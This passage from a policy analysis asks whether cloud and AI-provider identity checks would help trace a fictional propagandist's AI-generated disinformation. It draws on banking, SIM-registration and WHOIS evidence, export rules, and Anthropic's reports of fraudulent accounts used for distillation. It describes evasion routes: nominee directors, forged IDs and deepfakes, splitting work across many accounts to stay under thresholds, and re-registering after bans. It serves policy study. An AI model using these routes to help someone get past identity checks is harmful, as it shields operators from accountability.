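| Login addresses and times | Yes | Only as a warning sign of ties to a country of concern |
| Purpose of use | Not required | Yes, as stated by Larch |
| Who holds the file | The reseller | The American provider, if it investigates the sublease |

If Larch tells the truth, both designs reveal Pavel's name. But he formed the company to avoid this, so he will more likely have Marta claim to own it. The reseller then checks her genuine passport and forms a reasonable belief about who she is, but it has verified the wrong person's identity. Egan and Heim would also have providers check government registries, but that check would support Marta's false claim if she is also the registered shareholder.

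The Commerce proposal might still lead investigators to Pavel. If he paid with his own card, they could take the number to his bank, which has already identified him. If he once logged in from home without hiding his internet address, that address would also help. Neither the card number nor the internet address is on Egan and Heim's list. Their scheme does better on Marta, because the Commerce proposal would not require anyone to record her name as director. She may be the quickest way to Pavel if she is willing to talk, since she presumably knows who pays her or which agent hired her.

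Egan and Heim's scheme would probably record nothing about Larch. They suggested a threshold at roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, and a few servers running a finished model use far less. Their longer list was meant for a different kind of customer. Combining that list with the Commerce Department's wider coverage would give investigators the best file on a small propagandist, but neither proposal estimated the cost.

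### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Commerce Department has not put the 2024 proposal into force. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after that. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the duties on foreign resellers and model training. The basic duty to verify foreign customers came from an order he signed in 2021, so the revocation alone doesn't explain why that part has stalled too.

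Export controls have moved faster. Under licensing terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026, buyers of certain advanced chips in China and Macau must run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. The broader rule of November 2026 applies to companies that supply advanced chips to data centers abroad. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), these suppliers must ask whether a data center's customers have ties to China or certain other countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. According to WilmerHale, a supplier who doesn't get enough information is even presumed to know of a violation. The firm also questions whether the bureau has legal authority for every part of the rule, since Congress has not passed the bill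 that would have expanded its powers over remote access.

These controls can reach further down the chain of customers than the 2024 proposal did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers and data centers that they may need to know who their customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the computing. But these checks are meant to find out whether a company from a restricted country is getting too much computing power. Someone checking Larch Digital for this purpose could stop after establishing that it had no Chinese parent, and never learn about Pavel.

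For most other customers, identity checks remain the provider's choice. Commenters told the department in 2021 that cloud providers collected no uniform set of details before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. The bureau believed in 2024 that many providers already collected the information it proposed to require, but collecting a name is easier than verifying it. Anthropic, a model developer, goes further and checks the ID and a selfie of some Claude users. The Commerce proposal would not have required selfies. If cloud providers still ask for as little as they did in 2021, a person may face a stricter check to use Claude than to rent a server and run an open-weight model on it.

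## How well identity checks work in banking, telecoms and AI services

The Commerce Department's rule has never taken effect, so nobody knows from experience how often a cloud provider following it would record a false name. But banks, phone companies and the firms that set up companies have had similar duties for years, and researchers have tested some of them. The tests show fairly well how often a business asks for identification at all. There is much less evidence on how often the identification is genuine, or how many cases investigators have used it to solve.

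### Buying a company without giving a name

Pavel, the fictional propagandist, hid behind Larch Digital, a shell company (one with no real business of its own). Most shell companies are legal and harmless, but international rules require that authorities be able to find out who really owns them. In practice, this depends mostly on corporate service providers, the firms that register companies for clients.

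In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms follow the rules. Around 2010 and 2011, they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company for ordinary reasons, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and most asked which identity documents the firm would need. A firm passed if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, partly passed if it asked for weaker proof, and failed if it asked for no proof.

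Of the firms that replied, including those that refused, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) breaks down 7,146 of these approaches: 4,365 got no answer, 747 a refusal, 1,418 a request for some identification, and 616 an offer with no identification required. About 30 percent of the firms willing to sell a company would therefore apparently have sold one without finding out who the buyer was.

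A criminal needs only one such offer. If the firms' answers are independent, getting one at this rate would take 11 or 12 emails on average, and someone who sent 25 would have about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one.

Firms in tax havens checked identity more reliably than those in rich countries. It took more than 25 approaches to find an offshore firm that asked for no identity documents, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. American firms were especially lax. In a separate US sample, 41.5 percent of those that replied asked for no documents, and only 10 of 1,722 asked for a certified photo ID. The United States did not license such firms at the time. Several countries that did regulate them had near-perfect records, which suggests that regulation can work if it is enforced.

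The researchers also randomly varied the emails to see what made firms more careful. In the international sample, a consultant from a wealthy country with little corruption, such as Norway, got an offer with no identification required 8.7 percent of the time. The rate was 8.9 percent for a consultant from a country known for corruption who also worked in government procurement, and 5.4 percent for a customer whose nationality and work for a Muslim charity were meant to suggest terrorist financing. Telling firms about the rules or the penalties for breaking them did not make them more likely to comply. When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of firms demanding certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent. The share demanding no identification also fell, to 6 percent, so the offer may also have put some firms off.

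The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches, after a decade in which many countries adopted stricter rules on company ownership.

| Outcome, as a share of all approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified photo ID required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Weaker identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

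The second round used a different pool of firms, so the small rise in the last row may not reflect a real change. But it is hard to see any improvement in these numbers. Findley and colleagues also compared countries' laws in 2010 with how their firms behaved in the first experiment. The laws accounted for about 17 percent of the variation. The paper calls this a relatively strong relationship, which seems like an overstatement.

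Public registers of beneficial owners were a popular reform of that decade. The information in them generally went unverified, and Britain's register came to include an entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven". In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities.

Amazon and Microsoft have more to lose than a two-person incorporation firm and far more staff to check documents, so the 30 percent figure is probably a poor guide to their checks. A small reseller of cloud computing is more like the firms in the experiment, and a propagandist who needs only a few servers can try several resellers. The experiment may overstate the problem a little, since the researchers collected offers but didn't buy the companies, and some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

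### Banks and risky customers

Banks are larger than incorporation firms, and regulators watch them more closely. To test banks, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, legally set up companies in several countries and emailed about 5,000 banks to ask for a business account. They contacted each bank up to three times, sending 15,563 requests in all, and received replies to 22.7 percent of them.

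Some of the companies came from low-risk countries such as New Zealand, and others from tax havens or countries with a reputation for corruption or terrorism. Under international rules, banks should have scrutinized the riskier companies more, but for the most part they didn't. Banks were somewhat more likely to refuse or not to answer when the customer insisted on secrecy or came from Pakistan, but they did not ask for more proof of identity. Whether the company claimed a turnover of $500,000 or $30 million made no difference either. The researchers concluded that bank employees follow a standard script. PoliSciData's *Global Experiment*, a summary of the version published in 2025, is milder and calls the banks "moderately responsive" to risk, but also says the effects were small.

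The Commerce proposal would have let each provider fit its checks to its own assessment of risk. If cloud providers behave like banks, they will instead apply one checklist to every customer. That would weaken a system meant to keep out dangerous customers, but it may not matter much for attribution, because a standard checklist would at least collect a name.

An identity check may collect the name of someone other than the company's owner. The emails came from research assistants who represented the companies but did not own them, so a bank that asked for "your passport" might have received the assistant's. The researchers followed up on such replies and counted the bank as compliant only if it made clear that it wanted the owner's identification. Marta, Pavel's nominee director, would pass a check that never asked about her relationship to the company.

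### What a year of bank reports produces

Critics of know-your-customer rules often argue that banks collect huge amounts of information for very little result. In testimony to a House committee, Anthony (2026), an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute think tank, said that American financial institutions spent $59 billion complying with the Bank Secrecy Act and filed 28.7 million reports on their customers, but that these reports prompted only 275 investigations by the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The Cato Institute has used the same figures to argue against identity mandates for AI.

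Estimates of compliance costs are less reliable than they seem. Cato Institute (2026) takes its $59 billion figure from a 2023 study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services to banks. That study covered the cost of complying with financial-crime rules in general, not just the Bank Secrecy Act. King & Spalding's *Potential Paths To Modernizing The Bank Secrecy Act* cites a 2024 LexisNexis study that put the total for the United States and Canada at $61 billion.

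The figure of 275 investigations is an estimate. IRS data for 2025 was not yet available, so Cato averaged earlier years to get 2,631 investigations and attributed roughly a tenth of them to bank reports. In an earlier comment to a banking regulator, Anthony gave a figure of 370 investigations from more than 27 million reports. Both figures exclude investigations that bank reports prompted at other agencies, such as the FBI.

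Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Cash reports, which are not based on suspicion, made up about four-fifths of the two kinds combined, but they start few of the tax agency's investigations. Of the investigations that began with a report, 89.3 percent began with a suspicious-activity report and 9.2 percent with a cash report (IRS, 2026).

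Investigators more often use the reports to look someone up after an investigation has begun, and counting only the investigations that a report started also misses this use. The IRS searched the bank reports in 94 percent of its criminal cases in fiscal 2025, and 88.6 percent of the investigations it opened had at least one report connected to the main subject. If Cato's estimate of 2,631 investigations is right, that 88.6 percent is about 2,300 cases, more than eight times the 275 that a report started. At the FBI, 16 to 40 percent of investigations in fiscal 2024 were linked to the reports, depending on the crime. Authorized users searched the database more than 2.3 million times, according to the *Year in Review for FY 2024* from FinCEN, the Treasury office that runs it.

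Agencies that want to keep receiving the reports have a reason to publish such numbers, and a search can turn up a report that doesn't help the investigation. Banks file more than 20 million cash reports a year, so many people who handle a lot of cash will have one on file whether or not it matters to the case. The best evidence that the reports are useful comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report. More than 72 percent said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These users most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding an existing investigation. The survey records investigators' opinions of a resource they get for free, so it can't show whether the reports are worth what banks pay to produce them.

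The lookup figures are closer to what a cloud customer register would do, because someone investigating fake accounts would already have a server's address and would want to know who rented it. But they still concern reports of transactions, which the Commerce proposal would mostly not have required. GAO found that at 11 banks, verifying customers' identities accounted for an average of 29 percent of compliance costs, and reporting for another 28 percent. A cloud rule without the reports would therefore avoid a good part of the expense, and critics who apply the $59 billion to it are comparing it with a much larger system. Supporters can't use any of these statistics to show how many cases investigators solved because a bank had checked a customer's identity.

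### Phones, comments and domain names

Many governments require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, wrote in *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016) that there was no empirical evidence that the requirement directly reduced crime. The GSMA has a financial interest in the issue because its members pay for the registration.

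Mexico introduced SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. According to a 2013 GSMA white paper, daily extortion calls rose by 40 percent and kidnappings by 8 percent between 2009 and 2010. This is weak evidence against registration, because drug violence was growing at the time and crime might have risen even more without the register. The practical reasons for the repeal are more relevant to cloud resellers. Mexican phone companies sold through thousands of small agents who could not always check what customers told them, and criminals had no reason to use phones registered in their own names. A false registration could also lead the police to a victim of identity theft.

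According to the same paper, a British expert group considered compulsory registration after the London bombings of 2005 and concluded that it would bring investigators no significant new benefits. This conclusion is more relevant to attribution than the crime figures are, though it is only a prediction.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments, and in 2009 it extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 daily visitors. According to the Korea Communications Commission, malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of the total to 13 percent in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no significant drop in illegal posts and observed that users had moved to foreign sites. It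 also reasoned that investigators could already trace offenders through their internet addresses.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service secretly posted political comments online for much of the time that the real-name rule was in force. The campaign ran from 2009 until the presidential election of December 2012, when the opposition party exposed it after a tip-off. Much of it took place on Twitter, an American service to which the rule did not apply. A well-resourced operator evidently found ways around the rule, and it took an informant to reveal who was responsible, although the episode doesn't prove that verified names are useless.

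The experience with domain names is more encouraging for supporters of a customer register, even though the records were never very accurate. For years anyone could search WHOIS, a directory of who registered each internet domain. In 2010 NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, checked a sample of about 1,400 domains and found that only 23 percent of the records were fully accurate by a strict standard. About twice as many met a slightly looser one.

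After the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, the companies that register domains began hiding most owners' details. Interisle Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that the WHOIS directory no longer identified the owners of 86.5 percent of domains, up from 24 percent before the change. That year, two industry groups that fight online abuse surveyed 277 security workers and investigators, who reported that the loss was still seriously impeding their work. People with a complaint are likely to be overrepresented in such a survey, but the responses suggest that WHOIS had been very useful to them despite its many errors.

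A false record can still be useful if the person who made it reuses the same details. If someone registers 40 domains under one invented name and email address, investigators can link the domains, and a mistake on any of them may lead to a real person. But investigators can find such a pattern only if they can search many records at once. Registration companies still hold the details that have been hidden from WHOIS since 2018, but investigators now usually have to request them case by case. A cloud customer register would have a similar limit because each provider or reseller would keep its own customers' details private, so it would depend more than the pre-2018 WHOIS did on each record being true.

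### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The most detailed recent evidence from an AI company concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude and does not offer Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

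Anthropic's September report described how Moonshot had forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Over one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If the traffic was evenly spread, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, so any one of them might have looked like an ordinary user's.

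The accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba were much busier. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to the company between May and July, and that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that an earlier letter from Anthropic to US lawmakers gave almost 25,000 accounts but only 28.8 million exchanges. The counts may cover different periods, and they show how hard it is to estimate the number of false identities from the number of accounts.

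Anthropic attributes failures at sign-up to false identities, fake or stolen payment cards, and access credentials stolen from legitimate customers, but does not say how common each was. Intermediaries that resold access opened many of the accounts. According to the report, MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. An investigator who traces an invented identity finds no one, and tracing a stolen card leads only to the victim, but a reseller at least exists and might know who its customers are.

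These figures show that an email address and a payment card are poor evidence of who someone is. Cloud providers told the Commerce Department that they normally required about this much in 2021. The figures do not measure how often passport checks fail, because many of the fraudulent accounts may never have faced such a check before Anthropic noticed them. Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorized reselling or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

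When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts connected to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. In a separate case in May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biologists in unsupported regions access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. A document check at sign-up would have made each replacement account more expensive, but Anthropic's report gives no way to estimate by how much.

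Anthropic nevertheless attributed the distillation campaigns to particular companies with high confidence. It looked for irregular activity across groups of accounts and worked out which organization was behind it. The names on the accounts were mostly useless for this, though they would have mattered more if Anthropic had wanted to identify the employee responsible.

### Forged documents and faces

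A stricter check requires a photograph of an identity document and a selfie, and software compares the two faces. The check can fail by accepting an impostor or rejecting an honest customer.

Researchers can measure wrongful rejections fairly easily, because they can recruit honest people. *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people. One system performed equally well across demographic groups but wrongly rejected about 10.5 percent of participants, give or take 4.5 percentage points. Another rejected Black participants and those with darker skin more often than other participants. If a cloud provider with a million foreign customers used a system that wrongly rejected 10 percent of them, it would have to verify 100,000 people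 by some other means.

Wrongful acceptances are harder to count because successful forgers don't report themselves. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, reported in its *2025 Identity Fraud Report* that digital forgeries of documents had risen by 244 percent in a year and made up 57 percent of the document fraud it found. It also detected an attempt to use a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real or invented face, about every five minutes in 2024. These figures cover only the attempts Entrust caught, and the company profits from alarm about them. The US Treasury supported the general trend in a November 2024 alert, which said that banks had filed more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often combined with forged documents. Also in 2024, a journalist at 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a computer-generated picture of a fake ID. This shows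 that such a forgery can work, but not how often. All of this evidence is about two years old, and both the forgers' tools and the checks have probably improved since.

Even a low failure rate in identity checks could leave investigators with false names in many of the cases they pursue. Suppose 10,000 people apply for cloud accounts, 100 of them with forged documents, and the provider catches and rejects 95 of those. Five of the remaining 9,905 customers have a false name on file, so more than 99.9 percent of the names are correct. But investigators look up accounts linked to suspected abuse, not a random sample. If they trace ten disinformation campaigns to accounts at this provider, the five false names could easily be among the ten.

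## Which customers a rule should cover

An identity check, however good, doesn't help investigators if the provider never had to run it on the customer they are looking for. Policymakers and researchers have proposed choosing whom to check by how much computing a customer uses, where the customer is based, or what kind of account the customer opens. They chose these criteria with large AI developers, Chinese companies and hackers in mind. An influence operation can evade all three criteria, some more easily than others.

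### A line drawn in arithmetic operations

Egan and Heim proposed checking only customers who use a very large amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. More computing typically makes a more capable model, and a high threshold also keeps the scheme inexpensive. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so a customer working at that scale can pay the cost of complying, and only a handful of models were that large when Egan and Heim wrote.

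A cloud provider can estimate how many operations (FLOP) a customer has run from the bill, without looking at the customer's data, because providers charge by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose it averages 30 percent of that speed. It then performs 989 trillion × 3,600 × 0.3, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸, operations an hour. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for large models at 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching that threshold would take about 94 million chip-hours, for instance 50,000 H100s running for 78 days.

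The conversion is a little less exact than Egan and Heim suggest, because the bill shows how long the customer had the chips, not how much of their capacity was used. A cautious provider could assume full speed, and a customer would then count as reaching the threshold after 28 million chip-hours. The total may also include inference, since a provider can't always distinguish it from training. Under the scheme, providers would keep a running count and start the identity check before a customer crossed the threshold.

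Any threshold soon becomes outdated. Egan and Heim cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models doubles every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year. But developers also learn to get the same ability out of less computing. If that efficiency doubled every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only an eighth as much three years later, and its developer would escape the rule. A government can't both raise the threshold to keep the number of checks small and lower it to keep equally capable models covered. Egan and Heim left this choice to regular reviews, which would also cover how well society could cope with such models. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, in the text that AGORA reproduces, gave no figure for large models and left the technical conditions to separate rules.

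### The computing behind 8,913 articles

Consider 8,913 articles, the count for one real influence operation. Suppose an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters writes them at 1,500 tokens each. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, so each article has roughly 1,100 words. For every token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2 × 70 billion, or 140 billion FLOP. The whole job takes:

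8,913 articles × 1,500 tokens × 140 billion FLOP ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100 running at 30 percent of its top speed does this in an hour and three-quarters. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the articles cost about $5. A model this size doesn't fit in one H100's memory unless it is compressed, so the operator might use two chips for half as long. The 10²⁶ threshold is about 53 million times higher than the computation used, and an operator would have to generate about 480 billion articles to reach it.

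These inputs are rough. The operator may discard most drafts, use a bigger model or write far more. The table adds a tenfold error for each of these possibilities, and the errors multiply.

| Assumptions | Total FLOP | H100 time at 30 percent | Distance below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft per article | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 hours | 53 million times |
| Ten drafts per article | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 18 hours | 5.3 million times |
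| Also a model ten times larger | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 7 days | 530,000 times |
| Also ten times as many articles | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 73 days | 53,000 times |

Twenty chips would finish even the last job in less than four days. An error in the assumed speed changes how long a job takes but not its FLOP total. At 3 percent of top speed instead of 30, the original job would take 18 hours.

Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme and acknowledged that the scheme would miss malicious uses of less advanced models, which they thought other safeguards could handle. A government could catch the 8,913 articles by lowering the threshold to around 10¹⁸ FLOP, about an hour of computing on one chip, but that would also cover students and furniture shops. Egan and Heim opposed a threshold that covered all AI models because they thought it would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the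 industry.

### Staying under the line on purpose

Bank customers sometimes avoid a reporting threshold by structuring, which means splitting an activity into parts that each stay below it. Some American customers, for example, broke large sums of cash into deposits below $10,000. Egan and Heim recount that few banks complied with the reporting duty until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Congress later made structuring a crime.

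A developer who wanted 10²⁶ FLOP without an identity check could buy a fifth of it from each of five providers. Splitting a training run this way is awkward in practice, because the chips constantly exchange results, and the exchange is slow between distant data centers. Providers might also notice the split if they shared information, though Egan and Heim warned that antitrust law might restrict such sharing.

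Inference is much easier to split across accounts. No article depends on any other, so an operator could spread the 8,913 articles over 90 accounts and need a chip for just over a minute on each. A threshold low enough to catch one of those accounts would also catch practically everyone who tried out a large model on a rented chip.

### Where the customer is based

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the export rule in force since 19 November, selects customers by home country. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department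 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and Zimbabwe.

"A large amount" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed the threshold (National Law Review, 2026). It would take only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, so this threshold too covers smaller clusters as chips improve.

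TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, while the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold applies to a customer's total computation. At 30 percent of top speed, 758 H100s would need about 14 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The export rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than Executive Order 14110 did, and WilmerHale calls its threshold notably low. It is still far too high to cover a propagandist, since the same 758 chips could in principle generate the 8,913 articles in about eight seconds.

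The bureau anticipated some attempts to split up rentals to stay under the threshold. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that capacity counts together across data centers that share their resources and workloads, even if they are linked only digitally. A Chinese company therefore couldn't stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of two linked sites, though it apparently could by renting 700 from each of several unconnected operators. The rule also applies when a customer from an unlisted country trains or supplies models for a company from a listed one, so using a front company wouldn't avoid the rule if the supplier knew about the arrangement.

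The supplier must also ask whether companies or people from the listed countries own or control any of the data center's customers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of the center's own know-your-customer checks. If the center refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. A data center that already provides this much computing to covered companies must get a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue doing so.

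Two exclusions matter for propaganda. The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them, so a Russian marketing firm that rents servers in Virginia falls outside it. It also exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the supplier files a report. A Chinese social network could therefore rent overseas chips to choose which posts its users see, but not to write the posts. The bureau reasons that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security, but the same document lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and recommender systems can affect how many people see disinformation.

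### The dispute over past rentals

Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. Some companies assumed that this did not cover chips in someone else's data center. The bureau now maintains that the requirement has always covered them if a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of the center's computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

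Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements as significant but contestable. The National Law Review more bluntly calls the ban retroactive, noting that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing delivered as a service. The words "for an entity" can be read to cover such services, particularly when an operator builds a data center for a single Chinese tenant. But the bureau's own earlier advice had exempted rented computing power, and WilmerHale notes that the bureau had lobbied for a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have a fair complaint. The dispute could also make tracing harder, since data center operators that fear penalties for past rentals have a reason not to volunteer their old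 customer files.

### What a headquarters reveals about a propagandist

A record of who owns a customer might help investigators trace an operator to its sponsor. If they had traced fake accounts to a marketing firm in Bangkok, learning that a company in Beijing owned the firm would give them a lead.

The check would do much less to lead them to the firm. A large data center may have hundreds of customers with Chinese parent companies, nearly all of them innocent, and the operator may not be among them. An individual renting in their own name has no headquarters to check. Pavel's shell company, Larch Digital, would pass, and so would a local agency whose only client was a foreign government. Many influence operations could also come from countries that aren't on the list, including the United States and its allies, and the check isn't designed to catch those.

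### Every foreign account

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal set no minimum size for identity checks. An American provider would have to identify even a foreign customer who rented an H100 for two hours or tried out part of a machine for free. The proposal also covered ordinary servers without AI chips, which a propaganda operation may need to host its websites or run its fake accounts. Of the three designs, only this one would reliably put a small foreign propagandist on file, though possibly under a false name.

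It would do so only at American providers and the foreign companies that resell their services. A European host with its own machines and no American owner could still rent to anyone.

The exemption for Americans leaves another gap. The text requires records only for foreign customers and owners, so a provider could check an American's driver's license and keep no record of it. An American agency could run a campaign for an American client without leaving any record with the provider.

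A foreign operator with an American helper might do the same. A student in Texas, for example, might accept $200 to rent a server for someone he met online. The exemption is for accounts opened "for use by" the US person, so his shouldn't qualify. But the provider sees an American with genuine documents and has little reason to ask who else will log in. Investigators would have to find the student through his payment card, as they would today.

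### Disinformation in the wording

The proposal treats disinformation inconsistently. It lists generating and spreading disinformation among the abuses that make a large AI model worrying, alongside discovering software vulnerabilities and controlling cyberattacks remotely. These abuses are meant to be examples of "malicious cyber-enabled activity", but the proposal defines that activity as an attempt to compromise or impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, networks or the information on them.

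Someone who breaks into a newspaper's website to plant a false story is doing this, but someone who publishes the same story on their own website is not. A lawyer might argue that 300 invented voters damage the "integrity" of information, which the proposal defines to include its authenticity. That argument seems weak, since a fake account doesn't alter anyone else's data.

This wouldn't affect the basic identity check, which applies to every foreign account regardless of how the customer uses it. It would matter for the exemption that the proposal offers to providers with a good program against abuse. Such a program must look for signs of malicious cyber-enabled activity. A provider could therefore qualify with a program that looked only for hackers, stop verifying its foreign customers, and fail to notice any who were spreading propaganda.

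The separate duty to report large models would rarely fill the gap, because it applies to customers who train them. The definition of training covers any process by which a model learns from data, so it would include an operator adjusting an open-weight model on a few thousand partisan posts. But the provider would have to report this only if the model met technical conditions that the department had yet to publish.

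### Checking everyone, or only some

Covering every account is expensive. If each check costs $39, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's figure, a provider with a million foreign customers would spend $39 million. If ten of those customers were running influence operations, that would be $3.9 million for each name, and some of the names would be false. This calculation somewhat understates the proposal's benefits, since the same records would help investigators of hacking and fraud, but it explains why providers would rather check fewer people.

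Under a tiered rule, a provider would take basic details from everyone and ask for documents only when a customer seemed riskier. The 2024 proposal partly allows this. A provider could fit its methods to the risks but would still have to verify every foreign customer. The Secretary of Commerce could also exempt a whole type of account after finding that it had good protections against abuse.

The stricter check could apply only to customers who rent AI chips. If they make up 5 percent of the million customers, checking them would cost about $2 million. However, investigators start from a published article or post. They can look up a website's address, and a social network can see the address from which someone logs in to a fake account, so they can trace the server that published the text. The text contains no address for the server that generated it. If the operator rented the two servers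 separately, the provider would have done the stricter check on a customer whom nobody could connect to the campaign.

A provider could instead wait for signs of abuse and then demand identification, as Anthropic does with some users of Claude. This costs little and may stop a campaign, but it is a poor way to find out who ran it. The operator can abandon the account when asked for identification, leaving investigators with only what the provider collected at sign-up.

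Extra checks make more sense for resellers than for every customer. There are far fewer resellers, and each can have thousands of users under a single account name. For everyone else, it may be enough to keep payment details and the IP addresses customers log in from, which a provider can record automatically at little cost, and to require documents from customers whose payments can't be traced to a bank. Nobody has tested such a rule, and someone who knew about it and wanted to avoid being identified would presumably use another person's card.

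## What records providers keep and what they reveal

Suppose a cloud provider has verified 100,000 customers, and one of them is running a disinformation campaign. The provider's register includes that customer's name, but a fake post doesn't show which customer is behind it. Investigators need another record that connects the post to an account, usually the internet address it was posted from and the time. The cloud provider can then look up which customer had that address at that moment. The time has to be fairly exact because providers reassign addresses, and one that Larch Digital used on Tuesday may belong to another customer by Friday.

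Providers' records matter more now that investigators can no longer reliably infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that individuals were using AI to sustain attacks that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers keep many records even where no law requires it. Heim and colleagues explain that providers need these records to bill customers, manage their machines and check that they delivered the promised service. The table shows what the main kinds of record could reveal about a disinformation campaign, although Heim and colleagues' paper mostly concerned companies that build very large models.

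| Record | Question it helps answer | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Who opened the account, and whose card paid for it? | Who was using it, or on whose behalf |
| Chips and hours billed | Was the server running at the time, and could it have done a job this big? | What it computed |
| Network traffic (addresses, times, amounts of data) | Which customer had this address, and what other machines did the server contact? | What the messages contained, if the customer encrypted them |
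| Chip measurements, such as how busy the processors were | Was the customer probably training a model or running one? | Which model it was, or what it wrote |

Billing records are better for ruling customers out than for identifying the one responsible. If they show that a server was off when a fake account posted from its address, the address or the time must be wrong. But in the earlier calculation, one chip produced the 8,913 articles in less than two hours, and a great many customers will have rented a chip for an evening.

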